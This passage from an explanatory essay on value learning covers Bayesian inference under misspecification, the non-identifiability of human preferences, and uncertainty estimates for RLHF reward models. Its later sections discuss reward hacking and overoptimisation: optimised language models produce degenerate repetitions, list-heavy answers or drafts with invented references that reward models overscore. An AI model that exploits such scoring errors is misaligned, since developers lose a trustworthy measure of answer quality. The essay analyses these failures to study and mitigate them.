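The first assistant predicts short papers 73% or 27% of the time, but the true rate is 78%. When no hypothesis is exactly right, as here, Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that for independent data, also under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

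This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to the probability the hypothesis gave it, averaged over outcomes as they actually occur. It is zero for a perfect hypothesis and is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. In the example, the divergence is 0.007 nats for "number" and 0.57 nats for "depth", so the assistant settles on "number".

Even a very small advantage produces extreme odds after enough observations. If one hypothesis is closer to the truth by 0.01 nats per observation, its average lead after 1,000 observations is 10 nats, or odds of e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1. After 2,000 observations the odds are nearly 500 million to 1. Luck can change these figures a good deal in any one case, but its effect on the lead grows only with the square root of the number of observations, while the average lead grows in proportion to that number.

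The closest hypothesis, meaning the one that best predicts behaviour, may be a very poor guide to what people want. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to achieve something important on day 100. One hypothesis is that this person enjoys boring tasks, and it assigns a 99% probability to a boring task each day. The whole record then has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. A second hypothesis has the right goal but a slightly faulty account of how the person pursues it, so it assigns each day's action a probability of only 94%, and the whole record a probability of about 0.00205. After watching 20 such people, the agent would favour the first hypothesis by more than 100,000 to 1, and might arrange for them to have more boring tasks. If the second hypothesis assigned each action 95%, the agent would favour that one instead.

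If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle. Berk gives an example in which the posterior doesn't converge at all. Something similar would happen if the head picked each kind of proposal exactly half the time. After 100 choices, one kind would often be ahead by six or eight, giving the assistant odds of about 400 or 3,000 to 1 for one hypothesis. Later the other kind would take the lead and the assistant would become just as sure of the opposite. This is the oscillation that Demski warned of in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

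Bayesian learning can even fail to find the closest hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated data in which about half the points lay exactly at (0, 0). For the rest, x was random and y was pure noise around zero, so the best prediction was always y = 0. Their learner could choose between this flat line and increasingly elaborate curves, but it wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large at every point. Although the flat line had a substantial prior probability, the posterior moved to more and more elaborate curves as the data accumulated, and its predictions were poor. This happened because a mixture of bad curves can give the data a higher probability than the best single curve does, and the posterior then favours the curves in the mixture.

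Grünwald and van Ommen's repair gives the evidence less weight. The learner raises the probability of the evidence to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. Ordinary Bayesian learning has η = 1, and a learner with η = 0 ignores the evidence. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. In one run with 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. Choosing η by Bayes' rule did not solve the problem. They leave open how often such failures occur with real data.

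SafeBayes would do little for the department's assistant, because it helps a learner find the hypothesis that predicts best, and in the assistant's case that hypothesis is wrong. With η = 0.4, an advantage of 0.01 nats per observation takes 2,500 observations instead of 1,000 to produce odds of 22,000 to 1, but the odds still favour the same hypothesis.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

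An agent could try to learn people's habits along with their values. But a head who had no habit and valued the short papers 1.27 more than the project would also pick them 78% of the time. However many choices the assistant watched, it could not tell her from a head who values depth and has the habit. A simple solution in this case is to shuffle the pile and see whether her choices follow the order.

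Armstrong and Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that no such experiment works in general. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further experiments would add nothing. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The one-line proof is that one possible planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.

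Without assumptions about the planner, the agent can't even limit its losses. For any policy it might follow, some reward function fits the evidence and makes that policy lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Three absurd explanations of the head's behaviour turn out to be among the simplest:

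- She values nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and chooses perfectly.
- She dislikes doing exactly what she does, and always makes the worst choice.

We can generate her behaviour from any explanation that fits it by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three absurd explanations add only a few instructions to that description, so they are close to the minimum length.

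A sensible explanation of human behaviour probably takes more bits to describe than an absurd one, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational. If the sensible explanation needs 100 more bits, a standard simplicity prior makes it about 10³⁰ times less probable. Evidence can never change this ratio, since both explanations predict the behaviour perfectly.

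The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language. A firmer, related result is that any explanation that fits a person's behaviour has a mirror image that also fits, in which the person wants the opposite and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever the person wants. The mirror image is longer by only two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposites.

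People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, or beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable way to pursue it. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, so designers have to build them in. This is why Armstrong's defence of averaging relies on them to define the correct utility.

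Paul Christiano reached a similar view by considering a simplified version of the task, which he calls the easy goal inference problem. The agent has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open, except in narrow domains such as driving to a destination, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough.

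Even a perfectly accurate model of people only allows an agent to imitate them, so making its predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, is not enough for the agent to do better than them. The agent also has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore sees the model of these mistakes as the main part of the problem, and doubts that it is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. A principled theory of what the brain optimises might not help either, because its most likely answer is something like reproductive success.

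### How much small errors matter

The identifiability result applies to an agent that knows nothing about how people make decisions. Designers might do better by building in a roughly correct observation model, so that the agent infers roughly correct values.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors different observation models tolerate when data are unlimited. If the agent assumes that people choose perfectly, it tolerates none. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it still learns which policies are best for the person, provided that in every situation the person sometimes takes each action and takes the best actions most often. The head of department doesn't meet this condition, because she usually picks the worse option.

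An agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality can rank all policies correctly only if its sole error is in β. A wrong β doesn't change the ranking because choices depend only on the product βU, so the agent misjudges the scale of the values but not their order. The scale still matters if the agent averages over hypotheses or weighs the head's values against the downside of asking her.

None of the standard models of human behaviour tolerated an error about how much people discount future rewards or about how actions lead to outcomes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that an agent with nearly the right discount rate is not guaranteed to learn nearly the right values, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means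 that both rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the learned and true reward functions is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

Large rewards can cancel out at one discount rate and not at another. Suppose someone gains 990 by entering a room and loses 1,000 by leaving it one step later. If each step counts for 0.99 as much as the one before, the visit is worth 990 − 990 = 0. If it counts for 0.98 as much, the visit is worth 990 − 980 = 10. A person who discounts at 0.98 will go out of their way to visit the room. An agent that assumes 0.99 will think the gain and loss cancel, and will attribute the visits to some separate liking for the room. Since the gain and loss could be any size, even a tiny error in the discount rate can produce a large error about values.

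The same paper shows that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred values. Suppose the head values the short papers 0.001 more than the project. With β = 1, she picks them 50.025% of the time. If she preferred the project by 0.001, she would pick them 49.975% of the time, so an error of 0.05 percentage points is enough to confuse the two preferences. On Skalse and Abate's scale these preferences are as far apart as possible, because the scale ignores how strong they are. But acting on the wrong one loses only 0.001 of true utility per decision, so a large distance on this scale need not mean a large loss.

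These theorems describe the worst case over all reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that the problem may shrink if designers can rule out some reward functions. A Bayesian agent does something similar when its prior assigns little probability to strange combinations of huge gains and losses, although the prior must not exclude the true reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also proved a negative result, but they were more optimistic. When actions are continuous, then for any set of observed actions there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the agent's model predicts, but whose values the agent gets enormously wrong. This person has to be biased at precisely the actions the agent observes, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

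Their positive result limits the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters to at most 2/c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. Here c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive again. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.14. Halving this limit requires reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value.

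Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails in some simple navigation problems. Their limits for particular biases can also be too loose to be useful. For example, with two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.98 for the person and 0.99 for the model, their formula allows a divergence of up to 200 nats. Skalse and Abate object that the error measure is unsuitable because two reward functions with nearly equal parameters can rank all policies in opposite orders.

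The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more reassuring than their theorems. In three small grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or cared too little about the future, and the agent had to infer how much reaching a goal was worth. In Lunar Lander, a simple video game, the agent had to infer where a player was trying to land. Ten people played, and they often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players and gave the agent a series of models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The agent inferred the landing site more accurately as the model came closer to the players' behaviour, and no small error in the model produced a large error about the goal.

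These tests were easier than learning human values because the agent already knew what kind of goal the player had, and only one number was unknown in each test. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the evidence is enough to identify one reward function, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

### When irrational behaviour is informative

People's irrationality can also make their values easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They ran exact Bayesian inference in 20 small random worlds, with 64 possible reward functions in each. When the agent knew the person's bias, it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least one strength of every type of bias except the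 one based on how people perceive gains and losses.

A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver wants to merge between two cars and has one of four possible sets of preferences. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever their preferences. One who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little to them, but goes off the road to overtake if speed matters a lot. The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent assigned to the true preferences, calculated from the paper's results. It also shows how similar the true reward function was to the one that a separate method recovered, where 1 is a perfect match.

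| Steps planned ahead | Probability of the true preferences | Similarity of recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

Since there were four possibilities, 25% is no better than guessing.

Random errors can reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If the head of department always made the best choice, the assistant would learn which proposal she preferred but not by how much. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she picks the better proposal 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more and 88% of the time when it is worth 2 more. An assistant that knows β can work out the difference in value from how often she errs.

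This depends on the agent knowing the person's bias. When Chan and colleagues had the agent use the standard Boltzmann model for people who had other biases, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. An agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

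An approximate model of the person's bias was often good enough. In many cases, an agent that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an agent that knew the person was short-sighted but had the wrong formula for it. The department's assistant might therefore do well if it knew that busy people approve whatever is on top of the pile, even without knowing how often they do.

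Chan and colleagues used simulated people because checking an inference about someone's values requires knowing that person's true reward function, which they could not know for real people. Inferring it from a person's behaviour or statements would mean relying on the experimenters' own assumptions about human irrationality, and any error in those assumptions would also distort the test.

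## Uncertainty estimates in learned reward models

Developers of language models usually cannot list every value hypothesis and calculate its exact odds, as the department's assistant could. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model with millions or billions of weights to predict which answer people prefer. Each setting of the weights is in effect a value hypothesis, and nobody can calculate the posterior over all possible settings. Researchers approximate it and hope the approximation is most uncertain where the reward model is most wrong.

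To test a reward model's uncertainty estimates directly, researchers would measure its error on off-distribution answers, such as those that heavy optimisation produces, and check whether the estimated uncertainty was larger where the error was larger. Most experiments have checked only whether using the uncertainty estimates leads to better answers.

### From comparisons to a mean and a spread

A reward model gives each answer a score r. Training usually assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

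1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1, so an option whose reward is higher by 1 again has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Developers then optimise a language model against these scores. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Both methods favour answers whose scores are too high.

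An ordinary reward model produces a score with no measure of uncertainty. Researchers have several ways to add one:

- Ensemble: they train several reward models that differ only in their random starting points or the order of the data. The average score is the mean, and the standard deviation of the scores is the spread.
- Laplace approximation: they train one reward model, then measure how quickly its fit worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. They treat the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, narrow in directions where the fit worsens quickly and wide where it hardly changes.
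- Bayesian last layer: they estimate uncertainty only for the network's final layer, which turns a list of the answer's features into a score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this for about 512 weights on top of a frozen language model, and uses the result to decide which comparisons to ask people about. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the features as uncertain too.

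Suppose the department trains a reward model on drafts of papers, and the model's final layer uses two features, clarity and the number of invented references. None of the training drafts has invented references. After training, the weight on clarity has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the weight on invented references keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.

An honest draft with a clarity of 2 has a mean score of 2 and a variance of 2² × 0.1² = 0.04, so its standard deviation is 0.2. An equally clear draft with three invented references also has a mean score of 2, but its variance is 0.04 + 3² × 1 = 9.04, so its standard deviation is about 3. In this example, the uncertainty correctly grows where the reward model lacks evidence.

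This works only because one of the features counts invented references. If the frozen layers don't distinguish real references from invented ones, both drafts have the same features and the same standard deviation of 0.2. A Bayesian last layer represents uncertainty about how much each feature matters, but not about whether a feature is missing.

Even a correct spread makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected value, since both drafts have a mean of 2. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for uncertain rewards, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a version for language models. Reinforcement learning often uses an answer's advantage, which is how far its score exceeds the average for other answers to the same prompt. With a Laplace approximation for the last layer, replacing every advantage with its posterior mean gives exactly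 the ordinary training update.

The spread matters only if developers use it in some other way. For example, they can calculate the probability that an advantage has the wrong sign. For an advantage of 1, this probability is 16% if the standard deviation is 1 and about 2% if the standard deviation is 0.5.

### When the data leave some weights undetermined

A better approximation to the posterior does not always give better predictions. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers small enough for a slow simulation method to closely approximate the posterior over all their weights. Averaging predictions over this posterior worked well on ordinary test images but often badly on altered ones. In one case, taken from earlier work, the Bayesian average beat a single conventionally trained network by more than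 5 percentage points on unaltered images, but classified 44% of heavily pixelated images correctly, against the single network's 69%.

Their explanation starts with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the corner pixels are always black and have a value of zero. The weight on a corner pixel always multiplies zero, so it cannot affect predictions on the training images. Every value of this weight therefore fits the data equally well, and its posterior equals its prior. If a new image has noise in the corner, the weight does affect the prediction, and the Bayesian average combines many networks that each respond to the corner in a different, random way. Conventional training instead chooses the single most probable setting of the weights. Under the usual priors, that setting is zero for this weight, so the network ignores the corner.

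These random responses cancel out when the score depends linearly on the weights, which is why the invented references left the mean score at 2. But a typical unit inside a network outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the digit contributes 1 to the total and the noisy corner contributes 3w, where w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. With w = 0 the output is 1. Averaged over w, the output is about 1.76, because negative totals count as zero and so no longer cancel the large positive ones. The noise has changed the average prediction although it has nothing to do with the digit.

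Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. The hypotheses here include weights that handle the altered images well, but the data never narrow the posterior around them. In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, by contrast, the model's assumption about noise was false.

Most uncertainty methods for reward models avoid this failure. A Bayesian last layer is linear in its uncertain weights, and the usual form of the Laplace approximation treats the whole network as linear in its weights, so in both cases the mean is the conventional model's score. An ensemble avoids the failure because each member is trained conventionally, which moves the undetermined weights towards zero.

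Ignoring an unfamiliar input is only safe if it is irrelevant, and invented references matter a great deal to the quality of a paper. If every member of an ensemble gives them zero weight, the spread of the members' scores will be narrow even though the training data contain no evidence about invented references. The scores would differ more if training did not pull weights towards zero, because weights that the data don't determine would then stay at their different starting values.

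Izmailov and colleagues' remedy would create the same difficulty in a reward model. They use a prior with very little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This made their classifiers considerably more accurate on altered images but did not completely solve the problem. In the department's reward model, such a prior would put nearly all the probability on a weight close to zero for invented references, and the warning would disappear.

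### Ensembles and the errors their members share

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles in a setting where the true score could be measured. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used its labels to train much smaller proxy models, mostly with 44 million parameters. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

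They trained ensembles of five proxies and combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, and its last column shows the mean minus half the variance.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member objects | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
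| All find it fairly good | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All are wrong about it | 4 from each | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The cautious rules rank the first answer below the second, even though its mean is higher. But every rule ranks the third answer highest, however bad it really is.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final true score over single reward models by up to about 30% when the labels were accurate, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. With wrong labels, using the mean still led to overoptimisation, where the true score eventually falls as optimisation continues, but the two cautious rules prevented this. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which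 noticeably reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between ensemble members, which almost tripled when they trained against the mean with accurate labels. With wrong labels, it grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only about 20% when they penalised variance. This suggests that optimisation finds answers the members disagree on. However, they did not compare variance with error for individual answers, so they inferred the quality of the uncertainty estimates mainly from better scores.

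Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) used preferences from real people and looked for errors shared by all members of an ensemble. Their three tasks were summarising online posts, writing factually accurate news summaries and acting as a helpful assistant. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, for a total of 25.

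The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Similar accuracy on familiar data was therefore a poor guide to how the models would behave under optimisation.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked best when their members came from different pretraining runs. In one test on summaries of online posts, the summary chosen by such an ensemble beat one from the unoptimised model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it might have shared some of the errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as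 the judge, they found more reward hacking.

They then examined how optimised answers had gone wrong. About 8% of the assistant's answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning, the figure was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter and removed numbers, since a summary with little information contains few errors.

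All members of the ensemble had learned to associate the same surface features with quality, so disagreement between them did not reveal their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may make the same extrapolation errors. These errors appeared in ordinary training, without a deliberate search for them.

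Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied a Laplace approximation to a small set of weights added to adapt a pretrained network to the task. In one example of optimisation going wrong, an answer about companies that give back to the community degenerated into repetitions of words like "ensure" and "quality". The proxy scored it 7.1, while the larger model that stood in for human judgement scored it −0.9.

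Yang and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, as Coste and colleagues had done earlier. Without an uncertainty penalty, the true score began to fall once the number of samples was large. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance improved the results considerably, and combining the Laplace approximation with an ensemble improved them further. The penalty also grew as optimisation became stronger. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the uncertainty estimates were working, but the evidence is weak because a penalty can grow on average and still be too small for the worst answers.

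### Comparing uncertainty with error

*RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates the uncertainty estimates themselves, comparing ensembles and Bayesian last layers, and observes that earlier studies mostly judged a method by its effect on later training. Each reward model gives an interval for every score, and the intervals for two answers imply bounds on the probability that people prefer one to the other. If one answer scores between 1.5 and 2.5 and another between 0.2 and 1.0, the first leads by at least 0.5 and at most 2.3, so people should prefer it between 62% and 91% of the time. If they prefer it in only 55% of such cases, the lower bound is about 7 percentage points too high.

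*RewardUQ* also counts how often a model is confidently wrong, meaning that the two answers' intervals do not overlap but people prefer the answer with the lower score. The reward model's size and starting point mattered most. The paper concludes that most earlier work would have done better starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling than from a general language model.

These measures compare uncertainty with people's actual preferences, which is clearly better than looking only at final scores. But good results on a set of comparisons do not show that the uncertainty estimates will be accurate after optimisation. For example, the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons but still disagreed about optimised answers.

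*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) measures error more directly in process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution to a math problem will lead to the right answer. These estimates were consistently too high, especially when a weaker language model wrote the solution. Standard corrections performed poorly on out-of-distribution competition problems. The paper's own method did better and brought the average error close to zero across different models and problem sets.

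Researchers can check calibration off-distribution when the outcome is easy to verify. But checking whether a solution reaches the right answer is much simpler than checking whether an answer serves people's values. The average error could also be near zero while the errors are large on the few solutions an optimiser would choose.

Another approach gives a formal guarantee of how often a predicted interval contains the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict an interval of possible rewards, then adjusts the interval's width using held-out examples. With 999 such examples and a target of 90%, the method finds how wide each example's interval would have to be to contain its reward and adopts the 900th smallest width. During reinforcement learning, it gives less weight to answers with wide intervals.

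The guarantee assumes that new answers are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that nothing systematic distinguishes them. Optimisation breaks this assumption because it is meant to change the language model's answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer is a problem even without such a change, because about ten of every 100 new answers will have rewards outside their intervals, and the choice favours any whose interval is too high.

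Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports a much larger effect from using uncertainty, in simple simulated worlds. An agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and "trap" squares that appear to be worth 4 but are actually harmful. The agent has five estimates of each action's value and feedback from three simulated annotators. With Singha's usual settings, it divides an action's average value by

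1 + σₘ + σₕ,

where σₘ is the standard deviation of its own estimates and σₕ is that of the annotators' ratings. On a 10 × 10 grid, the discount reduced visits to traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes.

Singha built much of the connection between uncertainty and error into the experiment, so this result does not show that uncertainty reveals errors. The method assumes that the expected error in the reward is limited by a function that rises with uncertainty, which rules out large errors that everyone shares. The simulation also makes annotators disagree more on trap squares, where one annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with 0.2 elsewhere. With the other two annotators' noise included, the typical disagreement is nearly three times as large at a trap.

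Singha's comparison of partial versions is more informative. On the smallest grid, the ordinary agent visited traps about 16 times per episode. An agent that discounted only by disagreement among its own estimates visited traps about 4 times, so the annotators' built-in noise does not explain the whole improvement. An agent that estimated both kinds of uncertainty but ignored both when choosing actions still visited traps 13.5 times.

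An agent can also avoid traps without doing the task. The discounting agent's true return on the smallest grid was −4.0, which is what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 permitted steps, at a penalty of 0.1 each, without reaching the goal. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns, but the returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. Dividing by uncertainty also makes actions with negative values look better. For example, an action worth −4 with a total uncertainty of 1 gets a score of −2.

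### A bonus or a penalty for uncertainty

Researchers have mostly chosen such discounts because they seem to work. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the reinforcement learning objective and finds that the same posterior can justify either a penalty or a bonus.

The usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new language model and the original one. Here β is the strength of the penalty for change, not the reliability of human choices. If the reward r of each answer is known, the best new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

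(original probability) × e^(r/β).

Now suppose r is uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ². An agent that maximises the expected value of this objective again replaces r with μ, because the penalty for change does not depend on r.

A bonus appears if we describe training as a problem of inference. Imagine that each answer may or may not count as "optimal", and that an answer with reward r does so with probability e^(r/β), after shifting all rewards so that none is above zero. We can then ask how probable each answer is, given that it is optimal. When r is uncertain, the probability of being optimal becomes the average of e^(r/β) over the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the original probability of the answer. The result matches the formula for a known reward if we replace r with

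β log E[e^(r/β)].

For a normal distribution, the average of e^(tr) is e^(μt + σ²t²/2). Setting t = 1/β gives an effective reward of

μ + σ²/(2β).

Uncertainty raises the effective reward because the exponential function gains more from a high reward than it loses from an equally low one. (A normal distribution has no upper limit, so e^(r/β) cannot strictly be a probability here, but the formula is still well defined.)

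A penalty appears if the agent guards against an adversary. The adversary replaces the posterior p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward low, but pays β times the divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest value of

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q‖p).

When p is normal, the adversary's best choice has the same variance and a mean that is lower by σ²/β. The divergence is then σ²/(2β²), so the adversary pays σ²/(2β). Adding this to the lowered mean gives

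μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β) = μ − σ²/(2β).

The table applies the formulas to the department's drafts with β = 1.

| Draft | μ | σ² | With the bonus | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 0.04 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| Three invented references | 2 | 9.04 | 6.52 | −2.52 |
| Three invented references, which the features don't register | 2 | 0.04 | 2.02 | 1.98 |

The same posterior can lead to either a bonus or a penalty for uncertainty, depending on what is added to it. The bonus comes from a rule about how rewards make answers "optimal", and the penalty comes from assuming an adversary. Hahami and colleagues call the bonus Bayesian-optimal, but only under that rule and without any concern for robustness. Bayesian updating alone doesn't require the bonus, and ordinary expected utility uses the posterior mean, μ.

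If μ were the correct posterior mean, choosing the answer with the highest μ would give the best true score on average, and a penalty could not improve it. But Coste, Yang and their colleagues found that penalties did improve results in best-of-n sampling. This suggests that their means were too high for answers with a large spread, so the penalties were probably correcting a faulty posterior.

The adversarial formula includes several familiar rules. As β grows, the adversary weakens and the effective reward approaches the mean, while as β shrinks towards zero, the effective reward approaches the lowest score in the ensemble, which is a form of worst-case choice. For a normal posterior, the effective reward is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

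Hahami and colleagues recommend that multiple as a default because it leaves nothing extra to tune. But using it means assuming that the strength of the adversary equals the penalty for changing the language model, and they acknowledge that these play different roles. Coste and colleagues used a small penalty, β = 0.01, for which the formula would subtract 50 times the variance, but in one of their reinforcement-learning runs they subtracted only 0.1 times the variance.

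The normal approximation can also fail badly at such values. For the answer with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the estimated variance is 5 (dividing by four rather than five, as Hahami and colleagues do), so the approximation gives an effective reward of 2 − 250 = −248. The exact formula gives about −1.98, close to the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues note that the approximation can fall below every score in the ensemble, which no distribution over those scores could justify. They still prefer it as a default because five members are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

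It may be better to keep μ and σ separate for as long as possible, because a penalised score of 0 could describe either a draft that is certainly worthless or a promising one that somebody should check. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues more generally for learning calibrated probabilities first and applying preferences afterwards. For every expected-utility decision with yes-or-no outcomes, this is at least as good as building preferences into training, provided that building them in reduces the incentive to learn. This may not hold when people find it too difficult to use the probabilities well.

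All these corrections depend on an accurate σ. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training data often record only which answer won, so a 51% preference looks the same as a 99% one. They suggest keeping the annotators' confidence and training with a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Tuning the penalty can help if the model understates its uncertainty by the same factor everywhere. For example, if every σ is half what it should be, quadrupling the coefficient on σ² restores the right penalty. But no single coefficient can separate the honest draft from the one with invented references that the features don't register, because the model gives both the same mean and variance.

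## Searching for plans that exploit errors in the beliefs

A reward model that doesn't detect invented references does no harm until it scores a draft that contains some. If such drafts are rare, the department's assistant will seldom write one by chance. But if they also score far above their worth, and the assistant writes a million drafts and submits the one with the highest score, it will probably submit one with invented references, just as the highest of a million project scores was almost certainly a typing error. Search is therefore a harder test of an agent's beliefs than chance novelty, because an error that raises a plan's score makes the agent more likely to pick that plan.

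This is an instance of the optimizer's curse, which an agent with a correct prior and an exact posterior avoids however many plans it searches. An argument against strong search therefore has to rest on an error in the prior or an approximation in the posterior.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that trained systems always contain such errors, because a network cannot represent every function, its training data are limited, and training stops short of the best settings. This shows that the total error is almost never zero, but not that it is large or that a search will find it. Whether a search will find the errors depends on how they vary between plans and on whether the agent's uncertainty grows where they are large.

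### Errors that five estimates share

Suppose the assistant has five estimates of each plan's value, perhaps from an ensemble of five reward models. Each estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. We can split each error into a part that all five share, with variance 0.8σ², and a private part with variance 0.2σ². Averaging the estimates divides the private variance by five but leaves the shared part as it was, so the variance of the mean's error is

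0.8σ² + 0.2σ²/5 = 0.84σ².

The mean therefore has a typical error of 0.92σ, hardly better than a single estimate. But the estimates differ only in the errors they don't share, so their spread is about 0.45σ. An assistant that takes this spread as the likely error of the mean will underestimate that error by about half.

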